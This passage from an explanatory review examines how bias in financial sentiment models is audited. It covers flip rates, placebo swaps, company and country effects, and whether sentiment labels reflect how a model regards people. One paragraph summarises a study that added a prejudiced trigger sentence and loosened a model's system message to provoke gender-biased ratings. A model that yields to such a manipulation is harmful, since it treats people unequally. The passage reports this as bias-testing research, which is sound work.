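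In one pair, a swap changes the probabilities of negative, neutral and positive from (0.05, 0.47, 0.48) to (0.05, 0.49, 0.46). The average is (0.05, 0.48, 0.47). Both sums are about 0.0003, so the distance is √0.0003, or about 0.02. The label still flips from positive to neutral because their probabilities were almost tied.

In the other pair, a swap changes (0.02, 0.03, 0.95) to (0.02, 0.33, 0.65). The average is (0.02, 0.18, 0.80), and the sums are about 0.158 and 0.094. The mean of the two sums is 0.126, and its square root is about 0.35. The label is still positive, so this pair doesn't count towards the flip rate, even though the swap lowered the model's probability for "positive" by 30 percentage points.

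An audit that counts flips would report the first pair and ignore the second, even though the second shift is about twenty times as large. This matters because many users of sentiment models work with the scores. The first swap would barely affect a trading model that takes the probability of "positive" as an input, but the second would affect it strongly.

The study used the distances to find flips faster and does not report an average shift for each attribute. It is therefore unclear whether gender swaps often move the classifiers' scores, but rarely far enough to change a label, or hardly move them at all.

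### A shortcut for finding flips

In each model, more than 90% of the pairs in this audit produced no flip, so most of the computing uncovered no bias. Making the pairs took only a few hours on an ordinary workstation, but running the models on all of them required a server with three high-end graphics processors. The team therefore looked for a way to run the large models first on the pairs most likely to flip.

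They proposed ranking pairs by how much a small model's scores shift. Pairs that flipped FinMA's answer had a median shift of about 0.02 to 0.03 in the classifiers, against 0.002 to 0.003 for pairs that didn't. Even the larger shifts are tiny, about the size of the one in the near-tie above, but they are about ten times the smaller ones. When a pair that flipped FinMA's answer is compared with one that didn't, the first has the larger shift in the classifiers 88% of the time for single swaps and 85% for double swaps.

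The shortcut then has three steps:

1. Run DistilRoBERTa on every pair and compute the distance for each.
2. Sort the pairs from the largest distance to the smallest.
3. Run the large model on the pairs in that order, and stop when the budget runs out.

This worked well with FinMA. The top 20% of pairs contained 73% of its flips and the top 40% contained 90%, whereas a random order would find about 20% and 40%. FinMA has roughly 85 times as many parameters as DistilRoBERTa, so running DistilRoBERTa on every pair adds little compute. If compute is proportional to model size, an auditor would find nearly three quarters of the flips with about 21% of the compute needed to run FinMA on every pair. Only about one in eight of the selected pairs would flip FinMA.

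The ranking failed for FinGPT. Testing the first 40% of pairs found about 34% of FinGPT's flips, which is worse than a random order, and any benefit appeared only later in the run. FinGPT's shifts are just as unhelpful for finding FinMA's flips. For single swaps, in only 16% of comparisons did a pair that flipped FinMA have a larger shift in FinGPT than a pair that didn't, so an auditor would do better to reverse FinGPT's ranking.

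Starting with the pairs that had flipped DistilRoBERTa's prediction, instead of those with the largest shifts, gave small gains for both large models. The gains were limited because few pairs flip DistilRoBERTa's prediction, and almost none of those also flip the large models' predictions.

FinMA and FinGPT looked alike beforehand, so only a full run on both showed that the shortcut worked for FinMA but not FinGPT, and the shortcut is meant to avoid full runs. An auditor could instead test the ranking on a random sample of pairs before relying on it. Ranked pairs also can't be used to estimate a flip rate, because the method deliberately picks the pairs most likely to flip. The possible mix-up between DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa matters less here, because some small model's shifts did predict FinMA's flips, even if it's uncertain which model that was.

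### Gender in earnings calls

Whereas HInter changes the people mentioned in a text, Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh (2025) varied the speaker's gender in *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*. They used 2,184 arguments that managers of Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook gave in answer to questions on 80 earnings calls between 2015 and 2019. Each argument consists of a claim and the reasons for it. The task was to rate each one from 0 to 2 for strength, specificity and persuasiveness, and 0 or 1 for objectivity.

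Rating persuasiveness is a different task from sentiment classification, but in one respect it is more relevant to how a model perceives people. The rating is partly a judgement of the speaker, while a sentence about falling sales is negative whoever says it.

Three LLMs rated the arguments: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 27 billion. They rated everything first without any mention of gender, then once with a woman as the company's representative and once with a man. Besides naming a gender, the researchers added a prejudiced sentence to the prompt as a trigger and loosened the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a request. They had tried several triggers on ChatGPT and kept the one that produced the most biased answers. They accurately call the result an adversarial attack, because it tests whether someone can push a model into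 bias. It shows little about how the model rates women without that pressure.

The table gives the average size of the change from the original ratings, whether up or down. Each cell lists the figure for the woman first, then the figure for the man.

| Model | Strength | Specificity | Persuasiveness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.11 / 0.09 |
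| Llama 3.1 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.11 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

Two-point changes were rare, so a figure of 0.22 means that about a fifth of the ratings moved by one point. Most ratings stayed the same in every condition.

Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh's numbers suggest that Gemma 2 treats men and women more differently than GPT-4o does, although the researchers conclude that GPT-4o showed the most gender bias and that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were more stable. Gemma 2 has by far the largest gap between the genders. Its persuasiveness ratings moved by 0.19 for men and 0.09 for women, and its strength ratings by 0.19 and 0.11. Its changes for men were mostly upward and affected up to about 450 arguments. GPT-4o's ratings changed a lot, but by almost the same amount for women as for men, and the researchers note that the direction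 was similar too, so the change looks like a reaction to the new prompt.

Some of the change in ratings is also noise. The researchers had each model rate the same arguments three times with the same prompt and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. At the setting used for the gender test, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 scored between 0.83 and 0.90, while Llama 3.1 scored between 0.63 and 0.75. Llama would therefore have changed a fair number of ratings even without any mention of gender, so its small differences between women and men may be noise.

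Repeating the experiment with the gender label but without the prejudiced sentence would be more informative than the original. It would also be cheap, since the researchers spent about $90 on GPT-4o for the whole study.

### When the model plays the person

A third way to introduce a demographic cue is to include it in the role the model is asked to play. In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues gave 22 LLMs roles that varied in region, ethnicity and religion, and had them judge whether the same financial claims were misinformation.

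Here the cue describes the person making the judgement, while in HInter's pairs it describes someone in the text. A changed verdict is ambiguous because the model may be applying a stereotype about how gullible or suspicious members of a religion are, or it may be playing the assigned role and assuming that people in different regions know different things about local companies. Either is a problem for a firm that uses an LLM to check claims if a client's profile ends up in the prompt, because two clients could then get different answers about the same rumour.

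## When swapping a demographic word changes the label, is that bias?

Hadj Kacem and colleagues counted every changed label as bias because the two texts in a pair differ only in the demographic word. That reasoning fails if the swap changes the news being reported, or if the model would have changed its label after any small edit. Even when the model does respond to the demographic word, the label change may hurt the group in some sentences and help it in others, or may come from what the model has learned about particular companies and countries.

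### Swaps that change the news

The dictionary used in the five-model audit pairs "CEO" with "Assistant", "American" with "Chinese" and "man" with "autistic man". Each of these swaps can change what a sentence means to an investor.

Many investors would treat "The CEO resigned on Friday after a dispute with the board" as bad news, but hardly any would notice if an assistant resigned. A good model should probably label the CEO version negative and the assistant version neutral. The audit would record that difference as gender bias, because the dictionary lists "CEO" and "assistant" as a pair under jobs with a stereotyped gender, while a model that missed the difference and gave both versions the same label would pass.

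Changing a company's nationality can even turn good news into bad news. "The American steelmaker expects higher US tariffs on imported steel" is good news for the company, because its foreign competitors' steel will cost more in the United States. If "American" is changed to "Chinese", the sentence is bad news for the company if it exports steel to the United States.

Changing "man" to "autistic man" adds information, and readers assume that a writer mentions a disability for a reason. If a bank settles a lawsuit with "a man who said managers had ignored his complaints", the dispute could be about many things. Changing "a man" to "an autistic man" suggests a claim of disability discrimination, which might worry investors more. If the label becomes more negative, the label alone can't show whether the change reflects prejudice against autistic people or a sensible guess about the lawsuit.

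By contrast, changing "he" to "she" in "The CEO said he was confident about next year's sales" leaves the forecast, the officer and the company the same, so there is no good reason for the label to change. But even a pronoun swap can change a sentence's meaning. "Tim Cook said she was confident" seems to involve two people, because the name still refers to a man.

The grammar check in HInter, the tool that made the pairs, can't detect most of these problems. The check is meant to preserve a sentence's meaning by keeping its grammar similar. It discards a sentence in which "his" has become "him", but it allows an added word, so "man" can become "disabled man" (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025, *HINTER*).

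In one of the paper's examples, a film review says that not many people have seen *The Aristocats* and calls it "so funny and cute". The tool changed "people" to "non-masculine people" and "cute" to "manly", and GPT-3.5 no longer labelled the review positive. The paper lists this as hidden intersectional bias because neither change was enough on its own. But "cute" is praise here, and "manly" is an odd description of a cartoon about cats, so the tool had replaced part of the opinion that the model was supposed to classify.

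Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call pairs that should get different labels asymmetric counterfactuals. They studied classifiers that detect toxic comments, and their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a classifier should be allowed to label the two differently. They proposed leaving such pairs out of the test and concentrated on comments that people had rated non-toxic, where they expected fewer such pairs.

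*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of LLMs that sort emergency patients by urgency, excluded pregnancy and other sex-specific conditions, such as prostate and ovarian complaints, before swapping patients' genders. Financial news has no comparable list of exclusions, because whether a company's nationality matters depends on the story. Hadj Kacem and colleagues don't report how many of their gender flips came from pronouns and how many from job titles, so readers can't tell how many were reasonable responses to different news.

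### Labels that change after any edit

Even if the swap leaves the news intact, a nearly undecided model may switch labels after any edit. Placebo swaps, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", show how often that happens.

FinMA's reported flip rate for single swaps was 3.99%, or 399 flips in every 10,000 pairs. If placebo swaps changed its label 3.5% of the time, about 350 of those flips would have happened anyway, and the demographic words would account for the other 49, or about one in eight. If the placebo rate were 0.5%, the demographic words would account for about 349 of the 399. The reported rate is therefore consistent with demographic words causing only a small share of FinMA's flips or most of them.

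The baseline also matters for comparing models. Hadj Kacem and colleagues suggest using small classifiers as a way to reduce bias, because FinBERT's flip rate was only 0.58%. The placebo rates in this table are invented:

| Case | Demographic swaps | Placebo swaps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 0.58% | 0.1% | 0.48 points |
| FinMA, if unstable | 3.99% | 3.5% | 0.49 points |
| FinMA, if stable | 3.99% | 0.5% | 3.49 points |

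If FinMA is unstable, the two models respond to demographic words about equally, and there is no longer a reason to call the small classifier less biased. If FinMA is stable, its response is about seven times as large. The study didn't measure a placebo rate, which is how often a label changes when a non-demographic word is swapped, so its results fit either case. An unstable model is still a poor choice for scoring text, but instability and bias need different remedies. Averaging the model's scores over several wordings would reduce random flips but wouldn't remove a consistent bias in favor of men.

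Outside finance, researchers have measured how often rewording alone changes a model's answers, and the rate can be high. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, though the 14.9% alone would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias.

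The researchers also repeated an earlier experiment on 100 descriptions of patients, using two versions of Llama 3.1. They made four kinds of edit, such as swapping the gender or adding expressions of doubt, and asked three questions about treatment. They measured the change in five ways, which made 120 tests in total. After correction for multiple testing, only five tests showed a larger effect than rewording did, and none of these involved gender. All five came from the smaller model's response to exclamations and emphatic words such as "really".

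A placebo edit has to change about as much text as the demographic swap. When Yang and colleagues had the smaller Llama model judge whether patients could manage at home, rewording 5% of the text changed about 6% of its answers, and rewording 60% changed about 14%. A one-word pronoun swap therefore needs a one-word placebo, and a swap that adds a word, such as "man" to "autistic man", needs a placebo that also adds one, such as "man" to "local man".

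Running the same prompt repeatedly is too weak a control because it measures only the randomness in the model's choice of words. That randomness does need checking, as *EQUITRIAGE* did, because LLMs can give different answers even at settings meant to prevent that. In the Llama experiment, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the randomness between runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effects of rewording.

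To check that their method could detect a real effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. A test with 100 patients could still miss smaller effects. Rewording can also slightly alter the meaning of a medical description, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. The experiment shows that gender had no more effect than rewording, but it doesn't rule out a small effect of gender.

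Some demographic effects exceed the baseline. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the placebo word "standing" at the same point in the same texts and compared five models' performance on a selection task. On average, "Black" raised their F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.10 and "White" raised it by 0.02, while "standing" lowered it by 0.01. So the changes weren't merely the effect of adding a word. But the baseline comes from a single placebo word, and another might have had a larger effect.

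The rest of the sentence can matter as much as the swapped word. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and reworded them in 40 ways. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They tested whether one sentiment model gave significantly more positive scores to men or to women.

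In 13 of the 40 rewordings, the verdict differed from that of the original template. Nine changed from favouring men to no significant difference, three changed from no significant difference to favouring men, and one changed from favouring men to favouring women. This count overstates the instability, because a tiny change in the scores can move a result across the threshold of significance. An auditor who used just one template could easily have reached the wrong conclusion, but the overall lean towards men was fairly stable. Of the 35 rewordings of templates that had favoured men, 25 still did.

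Newer models can be more consistent, at least on some tests. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had two commercial models, one of them GPT-6 Luna, rate 500 places on qualities such as the intelligence of the people who live there. Both models' bias was at least as strong under the original wording as under four alternatives. GPT-6 Luna gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality in every version except one. That version used place names and a reversed scale, and the correlation was almost zero (−0.01).

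### Which way the labels move

Suppose an audit tests two models on 1,000 pairs, and changing "he" to "she" flips 40 labels in each. In the first model, 20 labels become more positive and 20 become more negative. In the second, 5 become more positive and 35 more negative. Both models have a flip rate of 4%, but only the second rates the versions about women lower on balance.

A signed measure, with each upward flip scored as +1 and each downward flip as −1, distinguishes the two models. Assuming every flip moves the label by one step, the first model has a net change of zero and the second has a net change of −30, or −0.03 per pair. If upward and downward flips were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 5 would occur less than twice in a million audits. That calculation treats the flips as independent, so it overstates the evidence if several pairs come from the same text.

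Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, used a signed measure for sentiment models that rate text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For each pair, they subtracted the score of the version about a woman or minority from the score of the version about a man or the majority, and then took the average:

bias = average over pairs of (majority score − minority score)

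The result ranges from −4 to 4, and a positive number means the model favours the majority. In tests of models in five languages, many of the biases found were against men, which a flip rate would not have shown.

They also recorded which labels changed into which, because an average can hide the pattern. In German, a simple word-counting model changed some labels from very positive to very negative when the swap made the person a member of a minority. A BERT-based model made milder changes, such as neutral to negative, and more of its changes favoured the minority, which lowered its average.

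An average of zero doesn't guarantee that a model is fair either. Suppose the first model in the imagined audit lowers its labels for women who run technology companies and raises them for women who run clothing retailers. The 20 upward and 20 downward flips would cancel out, even though both would follow a stereotype. An auditor would find the pattern only by looking at the two industries separately.

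The direction of the edit can also mislead. Financial news mentions many more men than women in senior jobs, so most pronoun swaps probably change "he" to "she". If editing a real sentence tends to make it slightly awkward, and awkward sentences get lower scores, the versions about women will score lower even if gender itself has no effect on the score. A test can solve this by also including sentences about women and changing "she" to "he". A gender effect should then raise the scores of these edited sentences, while awkwardness should still lower them.

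Yang and colleagues compared gender swaps with rewording in short professional biographies, which Qwen3-32B had to classify as a professor's or a nurse's. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But changing a biography's gender to female lowered the model's raw score for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. Softmax converts these raw scores into probabilities, so for an undecided model, the change would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%.

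Qwen3-32B's two scores were typically 15 or 20 apart, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed its answer. FinBERT's scores could have a similar lean despite its low flip rate.

### What models have learned about companies and countries

A consistent shift that exceeds the placebo rate still doesn't necessarily reflect how a model perceives people. Models learn from text in which some companies appear mostly in good news and others mostly in bad, so a company's name may affect the label much as a demographic word does.

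In *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford*, Chuang and Yang (2022) looked for such preferences in BERT and in a different FinBERT from Araci's. They gave each model the sentence "We should [MASK] the Tesla stock" and compared the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" for the missing word. They repeated this for 2,653 US companies.

This FinBERT gave "buy" an average probability above 90%. Both models were less favourable to financial companies than to other companies, but by less than one percentage point. The study shows that the names carry associations, but it did not test whether they affect sentiment labels.

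Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, tested whether naming the company changes a model's sentiment scores. They asked seven LLMs to rate passages from Japanese companies' earnings reports from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), first without the company's name in the instruction and then with it. Adding the name changed between 12% and 19% of the scores in five of the models, 33% in GPT-3.5, and 3% in Qwen2-7B, a small model that failed to give a usable answer for most passages.

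All of these rates except Qwen2-7B's are well above the overall flip rates in the five-model audit, though a five-point scale leaves more room for change than three labels do. The direction of the change depended on the model. The name raised 1,335 of GPT-4o's scores and lowered 493, but it raised only 309 of Claude 3 Haiku's and lowered 1,656. All seven models are now old.

Some of these changes may be noise, because the study had no placebo, such as an invented company name. Leaving the name out of the instruction may not always have hidden the company either, since the sample passage in the paper names the Nissan Group and the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers removed such mentions.

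A shift caused by a company's name could also be useful. A ten-million-dollar loss is trivial for Toyota but might be fatal for a start-up, so a model that knows the company can judge the news better. If the names had helped, companies whose names raised their scores should later have done better on the stock market than companies whose names lowered them. Nakagawa and colleagues compared the two groups over four periods for each of the seven models. Three of the 28 comparisons were significant at the 10% level, about what chance would produce.

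Country names have similar effects. *Fair Finance* (Fröderberg, 2025), a master's thesis at Lund University, varied the geography in financial headlines and scored them with three models. FinBERT gave more positive scores to Eastern headlines and RoBERTa to Western ones, while base-BERT favoured neither. Fröderberg suggests that the bias may arise during sentiment training rather than in the earlier general training. This is a single study with hand-picked headlines, so it's weak evidence about the cause, but it does suggest that a regional bias found in one model may not apply to another.

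Liu and colleagues found a more uniform pattern in the 22 LLMs they tested. Setting the same financial claim in mainland China or the wider Asia-Pacific region generally pushed the models' verdicts in a negative direction, while setting it in the US mostly pushed them in a positive one.

Researchers have traced one country effect to its likely cause. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) found that ChatGPT was more optimistic about Chinese companies than DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and its forecasts were less accurate. The gap shrank for companies that were also listed abroad and disappeared when the researchers added Chinese news to the prompt. ChatGPT seems to have lacked information about these companies, which is different from favouring Chinese people.

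Many of the "race" flips in the five-model audit probably came from swapping the nationality of companies. A label that changes between "the American firm" and "the Chinese firm" may reflect missing news, an association with the country's economy, or prejudice against its people. Only the last is racial bias in the usual sense. An auditor could test for that prejudice more directly by changing an executive's nationality and keeping the company the same.

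### When should the label stay the same?

Audits of this kind rest on a norm of invariance, which requires a model to give the same answer when only the group changes. Garg and colleagues state it formally. If f(x) is the model's score for a text and f(x′) is its score for the swapped version, then for every pair

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept. The formula leaves the auditor to decide which pairs to include, and much of the disagreement is about that choice.

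Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) object in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that the test doesn't account for how differently people write about different groups. They filled templates with words for six racial groups and had a range of language models label the sentiment. The models wrongly labelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often than average when the sentences mentioned White people. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the models were biased against White people, often about as much as against African Americans.

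The researchers doubt that reading. American writers often mention that a president or a CEO is Black but seldom that one is White, because they treat White as the default. Linguists call the default form unmarked and the other form marked. "A White cartoonist" is therefore a more unusual phrase than "a Black cartoonist", and the models may be reacting to the unusual wording. Similar anomalies appeared with default groups for gender and sexuality.

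This explanation is still a conjecture. Testing it properly would require training a model from scratch on text that mentions everyone's race equally often, which the researchers have not done. They suggest comparing "a White CEO" and "a Black CEO" with plain "a CEO", or with a placeholder in place of the race. The dictionary in the five-model audit has the same weakness. It contrasts "Black" with "White", and "autistic man" with plain "man", where the missing label already implies that he isn't autistic.

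A good reply to this objection is that differences in how people have used words may explain an error without excusing it. Garg and colleagues describe a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. The likely cause was that "gay" had appeared often in the toxic comments used for training, but the classifier was still wrong. An auditor who allowed for every difference in the training data would excuse the errors the test is meant to find.

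If a firm's model labels the neutral phrase "a White cartoonist" negative, that label is also wrong, whether the cause is hostility or the phrase's rarity. But the markedness argument does undermine inferring the model's attitude from the label, because a model can make this error without associating White people with anything bad.

Swapping a demographic word shouldn't change the label when the attribute is legally or morally irrelevant to the question. A CEO's gender doesn't change what a sales forecast implies, so a different label for "she" is a mistake even if the training data contained mostly male CEOs. But whether an attribute is relevant also depends on the sentence. In "The bank appointed its first female chief executive", gender is part of the news, and a model that ignored it would miss part of the sentence's meaning. A placebo test can't settle such cases. Yang and colleagues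 point out that their method measures only whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, and that deciding whether it should be requires a separate judgement.

A deeper objection, from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, is that race can't be changed while everything else about a person stays constant, because it is tied to where people live, how others treat them and much else. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this argument and reply that they change only words in a text. That makes the experiment well defined, but it also limits the finding to the model's response to the word "Black" in a sentence, which may differ from its response to text that a Black customer wrote.

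A developer could also easily make a model perfectly invariant without making it fair, by replacing every group word with the same neutral marker so that no swap changes a label. As Garg and colleagues note, the model could still discriminate through other clues, such as a mention of church or temple. If news about men and news about women mostly cover different subjects, a model could also label both versions of every pair identically but be accurate only on the subjects typical of men.

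## Does a sentiment label measure the model's view of the person?

Suppose an audit has dealt with the problems in the previous section. When changing "he" to "she" changes a model's label, the new label is usually more negative, and placebo swaps have much less effect. The audit has found a real error caused by the pronoun, but this may still not show how the model perceives women. Whether it does is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept its users say it measures, and the answer depends on what the label means.

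### What the annotators judged

FinBERT's labels get their meaning from the Financial PhraseBank, the set of labelled sentences that Araci trained it on. Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, took the sentences from English-language news about companies on the Helsinki stock exchange. They asked sixteen annotators, most of them master's students at a business school, to judge from an investor's viewpoint whether each sentence might raise the share price, lower it or have no effect. A sentence whose sentiment had no economic relevance was labelled neutral. The annotators could use only the information in the sentence, and they did not record whose opinion it expressed.

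A label can therefore be correct and reveal nothing about how anyone regards the person in the sentence. Take "The finance chief who saved the company from bankruptcy will retire in March." An investor would probably call this negative, because the company is losing someone valuable. The sentence praises her, and the praise is the reason the news is bad. These invented sentences show how the two judgements can come apart:

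| Sentence | Likely label under the investor rule | What it suggests about the person |
|---|---|---|
| The finance chief who saved the company from bankruptcy will retire in March. | Negative | Favourable |
| The board dismissed the chief executive whom investors blamed for three years of losses. | Positive | Unfavourable |
| The founder spends his weekends teaching children to read. | Neutral | Favourable |
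| A court convicted the chairman of stealing from the company. | Negative | Unfavourable |

Malo and his co-workers preferred the term "semantic orientation" to "sentiment" because financial sentiment depends more on the direction of events than on opinions. Their word list treats rising earnings as good and rising liabilities as bad. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict a judgement about investors. If its label drops when "she" replaces "he", it may have linked women with failure, or news about female executives with worse market reactions. Either would be a bias, but only the first would be a view of women, and the label doesn't distinguish them.

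The boundary between positive and neutral is also hard to judge. On a sample of 150 sentences that all sixteen annotators labelled, pairs of annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative, but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral. Malo and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to "company glitter", the routine self-praise in corporate news. Confusing positive with neutral also seems to account for 73% of FinBERT's errors, while confusing positive with negative accounts for 5%. The 73% figure is slightly uncertain because Araci made a slip in the sentence that reports it.

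Annotators might disagree about whether "The CEO said he was confident about next year's sales" is positive or neutral, depending on how much weight they give to a CEO's confidence. If a model labels the "he" version positive and the "she" version neutral, it may be giving less weight to a woman's word. This is one of the better cases for reading a changed label as evidence of how a model perceives the speaker. But the sentence is also close to a tie between the two labels, so the change could well come from a very small shift in the model's scores.

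Hadj Kacem and colleagues asked FinMA and FinGPT, the generative models in the five-model audit, for the sentiment "of this statement". They could have prompted these models about anything, but they did not ask about any person in the statement. Both models were also trained in financial sentiment, so their labels probably measure much the same thing as FinBERT's.

Sentiment can't be observed directly, so researchers have to check a score against something else. Bisharat and Hean checked whether scores agreed with human labels and whether they were associated with companies' results. The twelve models did reasonably well at identifying announcements with very good or very bad earnings surprises, and much less well when the surprise was moderate. Neither check tests how a model perceives people. A claim about how a model perceives women would need further evidence, such as a separate measure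 of the qualities the model associates with women, which the five-model audit didn't include.

### Sentiment towards whom?

Even for companies, one label per sentence is often too crude. "Airbus won an order that Boeing had expected" is good news for Airbus and bad news for Boeing. For *FinEntity*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators label the sentiment towards each financial entity in a text. According to *SILC-EFSA* (2024), the dataset has 979 examples with 2,131 entities, and about 60% of the texts mention more than one entity.

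Financial headlines that name several entities often carry conflicting sentiments about them. Of the 10,753 headlines in *SEntFiN 1.0* (2023), 2,847 name more than one entity. Of those, 1,233 (43%, or 11% of all headlines) carry conflicting sentiments, so no single label can be right for every entity in them.

Araci wrote that FinBERT should predict the sentiment towards the financial actor in a sentence. But the model receives only the sentence, with no indication of which actor the user means. This works when a sentence mentions one company and little else. It works less well when the sentence also mentions a person, because the person is another possible target and the datasets above label financial entities such as companies.

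In some sentences, the more negative label may go with more respectful treatment of the person. For example, a model might label "Maria Santos, a former employee, said the bank had hidden its losses" negative but label the same sentence about Mario Santos neutral. An auditor would record a flip against women. But the more readers believe the accusation, the worse the news is for the bank, so one plausible explanation is that the model gives more weight to the accusation when a woman makes it. An auditor can't tell from the labels alone whether this is the reason.

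### Regard

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), a study of text written by language models, introduced the term "regard" for a text's attitude towards a group, as distinct from its overall tone. A text has positive regard if it would make most people think better of the person it describes.

Two of their examples show how sentiment and regard can differ, with "XYZ" standing for the person. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

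Under the instructions given to annotators, regard changes only when a text gives new information about someone's characteristics. Being murdered by a neighbour is terrible, but it has no effect on regard because it doesn't lower anyone's opinion of the victim. "XYZ was laid off" usually describes circumstances beyond the person's control, while "XYZ was fired" usually implies that the person did something wrong. Financial news often reports layoffs and dismissals, and an investor might welcome a layoff that cuts costs or a dismissal that removes a bad manager.

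To test how well sentiment can substitute for regard, the researchers had language models complete phrases such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". They replaced the group with "XYZ" to hide it from the annotators. Three people then rated each of 360 sentences for both sentiment and regard. The table gives the rank correlations between sentiment and regard for the two kinds of sentence, using both human sentiment ratings and scores from the word-list tool VADER.

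| Comparison | How others see the person | The person's occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment ratings and human regard ratings | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER's sentiment scores and human regard ratings | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Sentiment is a good substitute for regard when a sentence describes someone's character, because such sentences contain many adjectives that express approval or disapproval. It's a worse substitute when a sentence describes someone's work, because such sentences tend to use neutral words even when people look down on the job. VADER and another popular tool both rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. News about executives is more like the sentences about work, since it mostly reports what people did and what position they hold.

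The correlations may also overstate how closely sentiment matches regard. The researchers picked equal numbers of sentences that VADER had scored as positive and as negative, which left out the neutral ones. Sentiment and regard probably differ most often in neutral sentences.

Regard also has problems. To score new text automatically, Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on 212 sentences, and it was right on just under 80% of a test set of only 30. Earnings news is very unlike the text it was trained on. Regard also measures what a text conveys, so an auditor could use it to assess what a chatbot writes about borrowers, but not to infer attitudes from FinBERT's share-price labels.

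### Stereotypes that sound positive or neutral

A sentiment label can miss a stereotype that is flattering. Suppose a model summarises two equally good earnings calls and describes the female CEO as "warm and supportive" and the male CEO as "decisive and strategic". A sentiment classifier would rate both descriptions as positive, perhaps with nearly identical scores, but a reader choosing someone to run a company in trouble would notice the difference.

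*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023), a review of 90 bias tests from 77 papers, criticises the use of sentiment to measure stereotyping. Its examples of favourable stereotypes are that Asian people are good at maths and that women are caring. Each is a compliment on its own but can do harm when people apply it to a whole group. Other stereotypes, such as those about food or dress, are neither positive nor negative, so a sentiment score can't detect them. Some sentences, such as one that says a group likes partying, sound cheerful but may lower a reader's opinion of the group.

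Of the 90 tests, 23 (26%) compared the sentiment of text about different groups, and the papers that used them rarely examined whether lower sentiment leads to harm. Across all 90 tests, 22% left it unclear how a good model should behave. The review covers tests of models that generate text, not models fine-tuned as classifiers, so its percentages don't describe audits of FinBERT. Its criticism still applies to the five-model audit, which also didn't test whether lower sentiment leads to harm.

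Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also question whether equal sentiment is the right goal. A model that writes equally hostile text about every group would pass a test of equality, but few companies would want to release it. The same negative story may also do more damage to a group that already faces a stereotype, because people tend to remember information that confirms what they already believe.

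### Errors that no word swap can reveal

A model can also work less well for one group without reacting to words about that group. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* compares classifiers' labels with self-reported moods from TalkLife, a social platform where users write about their feelings and tag each post with a mood such as "lonely" or "excited". The study used 1.7 million posts by about 147,000 people who had given their gender as male or female.

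The study counted two kinds of error. A valence error is a positive label on a post whose author chose a negative mood, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral label on a post whose author reported an emotion. The main analysis, which the researchers planned in advance, covered 18 combinations of model and post type (positive or negative). Valence errors were significantly more common for men in all 18. In a finer breakdown by mood, they were significantly more common for men in 115 of 144 cases and for women in none. Nine open LLMs, which the researchers added later, had the same problem.

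The models received only the text of each post, so the gap must come from differences in how men and women write or in how they choose mood tags. Counterfactual pairs can't show either difference, because both texts in a pair have the same author. A model with a flip rate of zero could therefore still misclassify men's posts more often.

Human annotators make the same mistake. In a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, annotators guessed which emotion the writer had felt. They were wrong for 27.8% of the labels on men's descriptions and 23.6% of those on women's. Classifiers trained on human labels may learn the same mistake, or men's descriptions may contain fewer clues to the emotion.

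The study also worked out how much this could distort a comparison of two groups. Let e be the share of women's emotional posts that a classifier gets wrong, and let Δ be the additional share for men. If both groups feel an emotion equally often, women will appear to express it more often by

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

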